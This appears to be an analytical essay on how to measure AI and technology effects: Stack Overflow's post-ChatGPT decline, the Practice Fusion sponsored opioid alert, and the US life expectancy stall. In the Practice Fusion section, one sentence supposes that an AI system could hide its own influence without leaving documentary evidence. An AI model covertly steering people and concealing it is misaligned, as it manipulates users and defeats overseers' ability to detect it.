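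The 2023 peak in retractions also came too soon after ChatGPT's release for chatbots to explain it. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median delay of 18 months between publication and retraction, so many of the field's papers retracted in 2023 were published before ChatGPT came out. It also found that one publisher, Hindawi, accounted for 74 of the field's 105 retractions in 2023. In an interrupted time series with its break at November 2022, Hindawi's clean-up would have looked like an effect of AI.

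Kousha and Thelwall found more AI-favoured words in papers that journals later retracted, as Gray notes. This doesn't settle whether AI increased the number of bad papers. AI may have made those papers worse, or people who were already producing bad papers may have switched to an easier way of writing them. Only in the first case would there be fewer bad papers without AI.

Retraction counts also depend on how hard publishers look for problems. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references, so comparing retractions with even a perfect baseline would have missed almost all of them.

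## The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where anyone can ask or answer questions about computer code. Programmers asked about 207,000 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and about 109,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2026 they asked fewer than 1,000, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals. The monthly count had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, though chatbots are an obvious possible cause of the later fall because they answer the same kind of question in seconds. The use of most words in biomedical papers had been steady enough to serve as a baseline, but Stack Overflow was already in decline, and we can't tell from its past counts how that decline would have continued without chatbots.

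### The decline before ChatGPT

From 2016 to 2022, the weekly number of posts (questions and answers together) fell from about 110,000 to about 60,000, or by roughly 7,000 each year. People have suggested several reasons, with little evidence. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* reports that criticism of the site's moderators grew from 2018, because newcomers struggled to post a question without having it closed immediately. The same article dates the slow decline to around June 2020. The pandemic can't have started the decline, because questions peaked in 2014, but a burst of activity early in the pandemic that later faded would fit the article's date.

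The site may also have been running out of basic questions to answer. With millions of answers in the archive, a beginner in 2022 had less need to ask anything new. If so, we'd expect questions to have drifted from popular topics towards rare ones for years before ChatGPT's release. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found such a drift after the release but no similar one between 2019 and 2022.

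None of these explanations predicts a sudden change in late 2022. Yet weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release, a drop that would have taken almost three years at the earlier pace. Had the earlier trend continued, there would have been about 56,500 posts a week, or 16,500 more than there were. This comparison is better than a plain before-and-after count, such as the 26% drop in questions with accepted answers in *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024), because it excludes the earlier decline. But attributing the whole gap to ChatGPT would still ignore anything else that affected programmers that winter, such as a slump in software hiring.

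### Four sites with less exposure

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, built a baseline from four similar sites where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. Two are programming sites, the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics. Their users could often access ChatGPT but had little reason to use it, because the free version scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

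The study covers 48 weeks before the release and 25 weeks after it, and applies difference-in-differences to the logarithm of weekly posts:

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β·Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

Here p is the site and t is the week. αₚ accounts for each site's usual size, and λₜ accounts for anything that affects all five sites in the same week, such as Christmas. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. Taking logarithms means assuming that, without ChatGPT, the sites would have changed by the same percentage, which makes sense when one has 58 million posts and another has 300,000.

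The estimate of β is −0.163. Since e^−0.163 is 0.85, Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts than expected. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 24%. The 15% is an average over the whole period. The gap began to open about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. If 40,000 posts a week is 25% below the baseline, the baseline is about 53,000. On these rounded figures, Stack Overflow would have lost around 7,000 of the 20,000 weekly posts anyway, and the other 13,000 were lost on top of the expected decline.

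The evidence is weaker for questions alone. They fell by 10% relative to the other sites, but this estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline, using different baselines. They used a weighted mix of other popular websites to predict visits to Stack Overflow, and daily traffic was about 12% below the prediction. They also compared questions on the 50 most popular topics with the same months a year earlier and found a marked fall, but the same comparison showed no fall in Reddit forums on overlapping topics. If programmers had had fewer problems to discuss that winter, the Reddit forums should have become quieter too.

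### Parallel trends and VPNs

To check for parallel trends, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced β with a separate coefficient for each week, measured relative to the week before the release. If Stack Overflow and the other sites were moving together before then, the coefficients for those earlier weeks should be close to zero. They report that activity on the sites followed similar trends before ChatGPT. They also allowed each site its own long-run trend, so that Stack Overflow's existing decline wouldn't be counted as an effect of ChatGPT. An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), included these trends and data back to 2019, and its estimate was 15.6%.

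Russia's invasion of Ukraine is visible in the 2022 data, but the results hold without the Russian and Chinese sites. Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content is harder to rule out as a cause. It began on 5 December 2022, according to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), five days after ChatGPT's release. *Unraveling the Impact* reports a noticeable drop in questions and answers after the ban. The eight-week delay fits programmers gradually taking up a new tool better than it fits a sudden change of rules, but it doesn't exclude some effect of the ban. Because Stack Overflow imposed the ban in response to ChatGPT, any effect it had is part of AI's total effect on the site, but not part of the effect of programmers asking a chatbot instead.

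A virtual private network (VPN) lets people reach blocked services by making them appear to be in another country. Suppose every site would have stayed at 100 without ChatGPT. Stack Overflow falls to 70, and the Russian site falls to 95 because some of its users reach ChatGPT through VPNs. The true effect on Stack Overflow is 30%, but the comparison gives 1 − 70/95, or 26%. VPN use therefore makes the estimate too small, as does any use of ChatGPT by mathematicians, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% a lower bound. It's a lower bound only if parallel trends holds. If Stack Overflow would have declined relative to the other sites that winter anyway, the true effect could be smaller than 25%.

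### Which posts disappeared

ChatGPT learned programming partly from public code, so we'd expect it to replace Stack Overflow most in widely used languages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how the trend in posts changed for 69 languages and related tools. Python and JavaScript were among those that fell most. The more projects used a language on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the steeper its fall tended to be (a correlation of −0.45). Moderation disputes would not obviously produce this pattern. It might arise if people were finding their questions already answered on the site, because popular languages have the most answered questions, but that decline would have been gradual and would not have started in November 2022.

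Votes from other users suggest that the quality of posts hardly changed. The share of questions with more downvotes than upvotes stayed flat, whereas it should have fallen if ChatGPT had mainly removed bad questions. But votes are a crude measure, and they did not reflect a change in difficulty. Han and colleagues used AI to classify a sample of Python questions and found that basic ones fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

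If Python is typical, the number of advanced questions across the site fell even though their share rose. They went from around 16,000 a month to 2,000 in December 2025, when the site received about 4,000 questions in total. Han and colleagues also conclude that easy questions disappeared mainly from topics with plenty of training data, but their figures show little evidence of a difference between common and rare topics. After ChatGPT, the trend in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points a week for common tags and 0.11 for rare ones. Only the change for common tags is statistically significant, but the estimate for rare tags is noisy because they have few questions.

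Researchers disagree about who stopped posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the other sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time users, 22% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% among those with more. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were the most likely to leave. They compared activity with the previous year's rather than with other sites, so if newcomers were leaving all these sites, only their method would detect it.

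In a May 2023 survey of 89,184 developers, ChatGPT users were only 0.8 percentage points less likely than similar non-users to contribute to Stack Overflow every week, a difference far too small to explain a 15% fall. But the site recruited most respondents through its own channels, so people who had left were less likely to take part. The comparison also leaves out ChatGPT's effect on non-users, who have fewer questions to answer when ChatGPT users stop asking them.

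### Italy's ban

If ChatGPT changes what programmers do, taking it away should reverse the change. Italy became a test case after its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. ChatGPT was inaccessible there from 31 March to 28 April 2023, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). The objection had nothing to do with programmers' work, so the ban is, in principle, a good natural experiment.

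Results from Italy's ChatGPT ban conflict. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. They later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users and four working days on each side of the ban. In the newer paper, less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days.

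In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that productivity fell by 6.4% during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Knowledge sharing, which they measured through code reviews, discussions and reported problems, didn't change significantly during the ban but rose by 9.6% afterwards. If access to ChatGPT encourages sharing, we'd expect the ban to have reduced it.

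Many Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day, and that use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot, remained available. If a ban stops only half of ChatGPT's users, a true effect of 12% will look like 6%. The ban did change some people's behaviour. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found less AI-generated text from Italian financial analysts, who also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms.

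Four weeks is very short for this purpose, because the gap on Stack Overflow took eight weeks to open. These GitHub studies also measured work on software projects, not questions on Stack Overflow. A more direct test would be to check whether Italians asked more questions there in April 2023 and fewer in May.

### Why the estimate stops in 2023

Stack Overflow received about 18,000 questions in December 2024 and about 4,000 a year later. The counts depend on when someone queries the database. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 1,442 for July 2026, while KIberblick's later query returned 1,175. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably a little steeper.

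Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their estimate beyond May 2023 because the comparison sites were no longer good baselines. Language models had become much better at mathematics, and people in Russia and China had gained access to capable ones. If AI eventually cut posts by 90% on all five sites, difference-in-differences would show no effect. Meanwhile, the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

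We can't apply the early 25% to the later decline either, because more people use AI now and the tools are better. A question-and-answer site can also keep shrinking once it starts, because fewer questions give experts less reason to visit, and slower answers drive away more of the people asking. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors in which high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate.

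As a rough baseline, questions fell by about 7% a year between the 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release. At that rate, there would have been about 82,000 a month in September 2026. Even if the number had halved every year from November 2022, it would have been over 7,000 a month. So on any plausible baseline, almost all of the missing questions are beyond the expected decline, and AI is by far the most likely cause of most of them. The evidence for AI's role is weaker here than in the measured comparison for early 2023, because it depends on no other explanation being large enough.

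### From fewer questions to poorer information

Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that people are confusing a change in how programmers get knowledge with a loss of the knowledge itself. The old answers are still online, and the questions that disappeared early on were mostly on familiar topics. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research which found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. That rise amounted to about 1,700 questions a month, which is more than the whole site now receives, so the new kinds of question have since collapsed too.

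The loss matters most for software released after 2022, because the archive has little on it. To find out whether public information got worse, researchers could collect common problems with recent software, check how often a web search finds a correct public answer, and measure how long after release that answer appeared. They could then compare the results with those for similar software from before 2022. They would need to include official documentation and GitHub discussions, since programmers may have moved their public answers there. *Coding Alone?* gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that developers' output on GitHub had become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and comments. It does not establish whether other channels make up for this.

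Researchers would also have to test the quality of the private chatbot answers that replaced public ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time, but it tested an early model, and current ones are far better. Programmers could now be getting better answers than they did in 2022 even while the public record gets worse. In that case, people without access to a good model would bear most of the loss.

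## A sponsored software alert and opioid prescribing

From July 2016 until the spring of 2019, patient-record software from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, prompted tens of thousands of US health care providers to consider opioid painkillers. A manufacturer of those painkillers had paid for the prompt. The alert applied a few fixed rules and was not a modern AI system, but it's a useful comparison for AI because Practice Fusion has admitted its purpose. Unlike the programmers who left Stack Overflow, who knew they were asking a chatbot instead, these doctors had no idea that a drug company was trying to influence them. We can therefore ask whether prescribing statistics would have revealed the scheme.

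### How the alert worked

Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free and earned money from advertising and from alerts that drug companies sponsored. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, reports that sponsored alerts were legal if they followed established medical guidelines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, the company began negotiating in 2013 with "Pharma Co. X", which sold three extended-release opioids. Extended-release (or long-acting) opioids enter the bloodstream slowly and are highly addictive. Reuters cited sources who identified Pharma Co. X as Purdue (*Opioid Kickback Probe Cites OxyContin Maker Purdue Pharma*, Insurance Journal, 2020).

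The two companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped it in favour of one that would increase sales. Practice Fusion's clinical staff designed the alert with Purdue's director of online marketing, who asked for changes to make prescriptions more likely. It had three stages:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
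3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

The menu listed nine options in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". It named no Purdue product, so a doctor had little reason to suspect an advertisement. In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with the immediate-release kind. Staff at both companies read this advice while designing the alert, but the menu still presented extended-release opioids as equal to the other options, even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

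Purdue agreed to pay $959,700. Practice Fusion had predicted that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra sales. The alert appeared more than 230 million times. In its first five months, it appeared during visits by 7.5 million patients.

### How it came to light

Investigators found the scheme through a lawsuit about something else. Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013, and her husband sued her doctor for failing to order a scan. Seven Days reports that the doctor had ordered one using another company's software, eClinicalWorks, but the scan was never done. Owen Foster, the government lawyer defending the clinic, began to investigate the software. His office won a $155 million settlement from eClinicalWorks in 2017 and then looked for similar problems at other companies. The criminal case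 against Practice Fusion grew out of one of these civil fraud investigations. Prosecutors acknowledged that they might never have discovered the scheme without the Monachelli lawsuit.

The first demand for Practice Fusion's documents came in March 2017, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders. The alert ran for two more years. According to VTDigger, a Vermont news site, it stopped only when prosecutors told the company that criminal charges were coming.

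In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History* divides this into about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements about the software's features, none of which the company admitted, so the total doesn't measure the harm from opioids.

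The companies' own records provided the evidence of intent. In early 2014, an employee mentioned Practice Fusion to the drug company's chief executive, who replied that "the key is understanding how it grows or protects scripts" (Brouwer, 2020). In May 2016, a Practice Fusion employee noted that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective. But the formal contract stated that the project would not encourage the use of the client's products, so an investigator who had seen only the contract would have been misled. One employee also told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. A lack of incriminating documents is weak evidence of innocence when people are this careful about what they write down.

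These records are much weaker evidence that the alert worked. The *Statement of Facts* reports that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. We'd expect this even if the alert had no effect, because it appeared when patients reported pain, and doctors with more patients in pain prescribe more painkillers. *Without oversight, electronic prescribing can harm patients* (Laine and Doctor, 2020) reports that over 140,000 patients received opioid prescriptions following an alert. That figure includes patients who would have received opioids anyway, and there is no baseline to show how many.

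### Why the national total looked reassuring

Opioid prescribing in the US fell throughout the years the alert ran. The CDC's *U.S. Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* show 81.3 prescriptions per 100 people in 2012, 66.5 in 2016 and 46.7 in 2019. A change in how the data supplier counted prescriptions lowered the figures by about 2% from 2017, which explains only a small part of the fall. Prescribing kept falling after the alert ended, and by 2024 it was 51.8% below its 2012 level, according to the American Medical Association.

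Prescriptions for long-acting opioids, the type Purdue was promoting, fell faster after the CDC published its advice in March 2016. *State-to-State Variation in Opioid Dispensing Changes* (Lyu, Guy and colleagues, 2023) used an interrupted time series with its break at March 2016. These prescriptions had been falling by about 1 per 100,000 people each month before the break, and they fell by about 6 per 100,000 each month afterwards. The alert went live four months into this steeper decline, so anyone looking for its effect in the national figures would have seen a change in the opposite direction.

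An influence can do harm while the total falls if the total would otherwise have fallen further. In this case the difference was far too small to see. Suppose that one in ten US doctors used Practice Fusion and that the alert made them write 6% more long-acting prescriptions than they otherwise would have. The national number would be 0.6% higher. In early 2016 pharmacies were filling around 550 of these prescriptions a month per 100,000 people, so the alert would have added about 3. The national rate was falling by 6 every month, so two or three weeks of decline would have cancelled out the alert's entire effect. The percentage effect on all opioid prescriptions would be smaller still, because *Trends and Patterns of Geographic Variation in Opioid Prescribing Practices by State* puts extended-release and long-acting drugs at only 9.2% of prescriptions.

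### Comparing doctors with their neighbours

To find an effect this small, researchers had to know which doctors used the software. From 2011, the federal government paid doctors to adopt certified electronic records and published which product each doctor used. In *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, a working paper from Columbia Business School and Boston University, Li and Zhou (2025) linked this list to public data on prescriptions under Medicare, the government insurance that mainly covers people over 65. (CDS, or clinical decision support, is the usual name for alerts of this kind.) They compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion with about 52,000 others in the same payment programme, specialties and areas, from 2013 to 2021.

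The averages for each group show why this comparison is necessary. The last two rows show a difference-in-differences calculation done by hand, which assumes that without the alert, prescriptions would have fallen by the same number in both groups.

| Long-acting opioid prescriptions per doctor per year | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion doctors | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
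| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| Baseline for Practice Fusion doctors | | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Excess | | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The excess appears only when we compare the two groups' changes. Practice Fusion doctors prescribed 15% less while the alert was running than they had before, and they still prescribed slightly less than the other doctors in 2016–2018, so either comparison alone would make the alert look harmless. If we assume instead that prescribing in both groups would have fallen by the same percentage without the alert, the excess is smaller, at about 0.9 and 1.4 prescriptions.

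Li and Zhou's own estimates come from a regression:

log(1 + Claimsᵢₖₜ) = β·PFᵢ × Postₜ + γXᵢₜ + δᵢ + μₖₜ + εᵢₖₜ

Here i is the doctor, k the area and t the year. PF is 1 for doctors who adopted Practice Fusion, and Post is 1 from 2016. X describes the doctor's patients, including their average age and health, and δᵢ accounts for each doctor's usual level of prescribing. μₖₜ accounts for anything that affects all the doctors in an area in a given year, such as a new state law on opioids, so β is based on comparisons between doctors in the same area.

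While the alert was running, Practice Fusion doctors wrote 5.9% more long-acting opioid prescriptions than expected, or about 0.8 more per doctor per year. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Their prescriptions for short-acting opioids, antibiotics and antipsychotics did not rise relative to those of other doctors. This pattern is evidence that the alert caused the increase, because doctors who were seeing more patients, or sicker ones, would probably have prescribed more of everything.

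Medicare's figures group all long-acting opioids together, so Li and Zhou used insurance claims for 43 million privately insured people to look at Purdue's products specifically. In areas with 1% more Practice Fusion adopters, spending on Purdue's products rose by an extra 0.15% while the alert was running and 0.53% afterwards. The alert alone can't explain increases this large. If adopters make up a tenth of an area's doctors and their spending on long-acting opioids rises by 15% to 30%, as the Medicare estimates imply, then 1% more adopters should raise an area's spending by only 0.015% to 0.03%. Purdue's brands may have gained more than other long-acting opioids, but are unlikely to have gained ten times more. Areas with many adopters probably differed from other areas in some other way too, so the comparison between individual doctors deserves more weight.

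### Whether the doctors would have diverged anyway

There is little reason to worry that doctors who liked opioids chose Practice Fusion because it recommended them. Practice Fusion's users had adopted the software by 2015, and the alert was secret and didn't begin until July 2016. Doctors rarely changed software, and only 0.08% switched to Practice Fusion in a given year. Its users had also been prescribing fewer long-acting opioids than their neighbours.

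Practice Fusion doctors also started from a lower level, so if the heaviest prescribers cut back most after 2016, their prescribing would have fallen by less than the others' even without an alert. Lyu and colleagues found this pattern among states, where those with higher long-acting opioid prescribing in 2012 had a sharper downturn after March 2016. But this pattern should only bring the two groups closer together, so it doesn't by itself explain why Practice Fusion doctors were prescribing more than the others by 2019–2021.

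Convergence may still have distorted one of the paper's secondary results. Li and Zhou report that the alert's effect was about 18% for doctors who had written no long-acting prescriptions in 2015 and vanished for those who had written around three. They suggest that experience with the drugs protected doctors. Taken literally, the same regression implies that the alert cut prescribing by almost a quarter for a doctor who had written 30, and it's hard to see why an alert promoting opioids would do that. Doctors with high totals in one year tend to have lower totals later, with or without an alert, and the regression as reported has no term for this.

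The evidence on earlier trends is decent but limited, since the Medicare data begin in 2013 and cover only three years before the alert. The gaps between the groups in 2013 and 2014 did not differ statistically significantly from the gap in 2015. Li and Zhou also tested how large a violation of the parallel trends assumption would overturn their result. They took the largest year-to-year divergence between the groups before the alert and allowed later divergences up to M times as large. The effect stays significant at the 5% level for M up to 0.75. At M = 1, which allows the groups to drift apart after 2016 as fast as they did in their most divergent year before it, the effect is significant only at the 10% level.

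The CDC's advice is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. Practice Fusion was free, so it may have appealed to small practices, which may have been slower to follow new guidelines than large organisations with staff to enforce them. Their long-acting prescribing would then have fallen more slowly from 2016 for a reason unrelated to the alert. The absence of any rise in short-acting opioids doesn't rule this out, because the CDC had told doctors to start with those drugs. Comparing Practice Fusion's users with users of other free or cheap records software would be a better test.

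Purdue's sales representatives are a less likely explanation. They had given meals and other benefits to some doctors in both groups, but adjusting for this lowers the estimate only from 5.9% to 5.5%. Other sponsored alerts could also matter. The civil settlement published by the U.S. Department of Justice lists fourteen such deals from 2013 to 2017, though no public finding connects the other thirteen to opioids.

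The alert probably increased long-acting opioid prescribing by a few per cent. The increase appeared in the drug class that Purdue was paying to promote, and the company had forecast it before the alert existed.

### After the alert stopped

The end of the alert should have been an excellent test. Prosecutors brought it to an end, so the timing did not depend on how doctors were prescribing. If the alert caused the excess, we might expect the excess to shrink after the alert was gone.

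The gap didn't shrink. From 2019 to 2021, Practice Fusion doctors wrote 11.6% more long-acting prescriptions than expected, about twice the earlier figure. The paper counts all of 2019 as "after", although the alert ran until that spring. The gap widened gradually until 2019 and then levelled off. Part of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from averaging. The earlier figure covers the years when the gap was still growing, and it includes the first half of 2016, before the alert went live.

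Li and Zhou conclude that the alert had changed doctors' habits. Some lasting difference between the groups could instead have caused the gap all along, in which case removing the alert would make no difference. The levelling-off is modest evidence that habit was the cause, since a rival cause would have had to stop growing in the same year that the alert ended. But three yearly figures after the alert can't date a change precisely, and two of those years fell during the pandemic.

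Addiction could also keep prescriptions high, if patients who had started on opioids kept returning for more. When Li and Zhou checked this, they found that Practice Fusion doctors gave long-acting opioids to 4.3% more patients than expected in 2019–2021, while the supply per patient hardly changed. The excess also persisted, at about 14%, among doctors who moved to a new city after 2019 and so had mostly new patients, though this estimate comes from a much smaller sample and is significant only at the 10% level. The result was stronger among doctors who had changed their main workplace, which also counts against particular clinics' policies as the explanation for the gap.

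If habit is the explanation, telling doctors about the alert might help them correct the habit. Li and Zhou found a smaller lasting excess in states where people searched Google more often for "Practice Fusion" in 2020 and 2021. They interpret these searches as a sign that people knew about the scandal. But the searches didn't rise when the settlement became public, which suggests that many came from people who just wanted to use the software.

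Removing a suspected cause is a less decisive test when the effect can outlast it. If the excess prescribing had ended when the alert was removed in 2019, that would have ruled out most rival explanations. Because it persisted, the case that the alert caused it depends more on the comparison with other doctors and on the company's records.

### Finding it without a tip-off

Li and Zhou used public data on software and prescriptions, so in principle somebody could have found the excess without a criminal investigation, but they would have had to know which product and class of drug to check. The official list contains 190 products of the same general type as Practice Fusion. An analyst who tested each of them against 50 classes of drug would run 9,500 tests. A result as strong as Li and Zhou's estimate for 2016–2018 should arise by chance about once in 12,000 tests, so the analyst could expect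 roughly one equally strong false alarm. In practice there would be more, because doctors who choose different software differ in many ordinary ways.

The investigation reduced those 9,500 tests to one. The companies' documents identified the software, the type of drug, the direction of the expected change, and the dates the alert started and stopped. The federal list named the doctors who had been exposed and similar doctors who hadn't. The effect was invisible in the national total, so researchers couldn't have detected it without that list, even with a full confession. They also needed the documents, because a 6% difference between the users of two brands of records software could have had many explanations. An AI system that concealed its own influence might not leave evidence like the emails Practice Fusion's staff left.

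### What nobody knows about deaths

Nobody has estimated how many people died because of the alert. Li and Zhou did not use overdose deaths because such deaths are rare and vary too little for the analysis to detect a difference. They looked instead at opioid addiction treatment programmes covered by Medicare, and found that areas with 1% more Practice Fusion adopters had 0.48% more patients in treatment in 2020 and 2021. Medicare didn't cover these programmes before 2020, so there is no earlier period to compare with, and Li and Zhou describe the result as correlational. It also seems too large for the alert alone to explain, as do the figures for spending on Purdue's products.

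The number of extra prescriptions isn't enough to estimate deaths either. An excess of 0.8 a year for each of 5,401 doctors comes to about 4,300 prescriptions a year. That total excludes patients who weren't on Medicare and most of the 97,000 providers who had seen the alert by the end of November 2016. It also doesn't separate prescriptions for people who would otherwise have taken no opioid from those for people who would have taken a short-acting one.

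Practice Fusion's records could support a better study. The menu of treatments appeared for patients who had twice reported a pain score of 4, but not for similar patients who had reported a 3 and had no chronic pain diagnosis. Researchers could link both groups to pharmacy and death records and compare their outcomes. They would need very many patients and would have to check that doctors hadn't rounded scores near the threshold.

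## The stall in US life expectancy after 2010

Life expectancy in the United States rose for most of the twentieth century and then almost stopped rising around 2010. Chatbots came too late to explain this, but feed algorithms spread during the same decade. The opioid alert raised prescribing among its users by a few per cent but did not visibly change the national total. The effect of a single influence is even harder to see in life expectancy, which combines every cause of death at every age.

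### What the number measures

The usual figure is period life expectancy, the average number of years a newborn would live if death rates at every age stayed as they were in one particular year. Statisticians calculate it by imagining 100,000 newborns and applying that year's death rates to them, one age at a time. Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, report 67 deaths per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24 and 13,834 per 100,000 people aged 85 and over. So about 67 in every 100,000 of the imaginary group would die in each year of early adulthood, and about 14 in every 100 in each year after 85. Life expectancy at birth is then

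e₀ = (L₀ + L₁ + L₂ + …) / 100,000

where Lₓ is the total number of years the group lives between its birthdays x and x + 1. For 2024 the answer was 79.0 years.

Life expectancy applies one year's death rates to a newborn's whole life, so it isn't a forecast. It fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021 because of the pandemic, but a baby born in 2021 would lose those 2.4 years only if the pandemic's death rates lasted for life. The measure is useful because, unlike the number of deaths, it doesn't depend on how many old people a country has. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports about 22,000 more deaths in 2025 than in 2024, based on provisional figures, although death rates fell in every age group.

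### How much progress went missing

US life expectancy rose by about 0.26 years between 2010 and 2019. Over the previous half-century it had risen by an average of 1.78 years per decade, according to Nautilus' *Baby Boomers Are a Transition Generation in Our Longevity Crisis* (2026). *The US life expectancy rebound* (Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in the 2010s lower, at 0.1 years. *The U.S. Mortality Crisis as a Preston Curve Reversal* reports that income and life expectancy rose together in US states from 1980 to 2010, but from 2010 to 2019 incomes kept growing while life expectancy stagnated or declined.

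As with the PISA scores, the size of the shortfall depends on the baseline. The table compares the 0.26-year gain with the gain that nine years at each earlier pace would have produced.

| Baseline for 2010–2019 | Expected gain (years) | Shortfall (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace from 1900 to 2010 (2.8 years per decade) | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Average pace of the previous five decades (1.78) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
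| Average pace since the 1950s (1.61) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Same gain as the European Union | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The 1.61 comes from *Trend breaks in life expectancy in the United States over 120 years*, which dates the first slowdown to the 1950s. Life expectancy rose by 3.80 years per decade before then. The European comparison uses figures from *An Introduction to the Supplemental Issue* (Mehta and Myrskylä, 2022). US life expectancy was 1.0 year below the average of 27 EU countries in 2010 and 2.1 years below in 2019. Three of the four baselines give a shortfall of between 1.1 and 1.3 years, so the stall is real under any reasonable baseline. The first baseline is the least reasonable because it assumes that the country could repeat the rapid gains of the early twentieth century.

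### Dividing the stall by cause and by age

Demographers find out how much one cause of death contributed to a change in life expectancy by changing the death rates for that cause, leaving the others as they were, and recalculating. Mehta, Abrams and Myrskylä (2020), in *US life expectancy stalls due to cardiovascular disease, not drug deaths*, did this for the two leading suspected causes of the stall. They calculated life expectancy as if drug death rates had stayed at their 2010 levels, and then as if death rates from cardiovascular disease (heart attacks, strokes and related conditions) had kept falling as they did from 2000 to 2009. For the second calculation, they extended the average yearly decline for each sex at each year of age to 2017. They measured life expectancy at age 25, the average number of further years a 25-year-old would live.

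| Life expectancy at age 25, 2010–2017 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change (years) | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Extra years in 2017 if drug deaths had not risen | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Extra years in 2017 if cardiovascular deaths had kept falling | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Cardiovascular disease matters more than drugs because it kills far more people. Drug deaths peaked in 2017 at about 30 per 100,000 people a year, while cardiovascular disease caused between 350 and 550 throughout 1999 to 2017. A modest slowdown in the decline of cardiovascular deaths therefore outweighs a very large increase in drug deaths.

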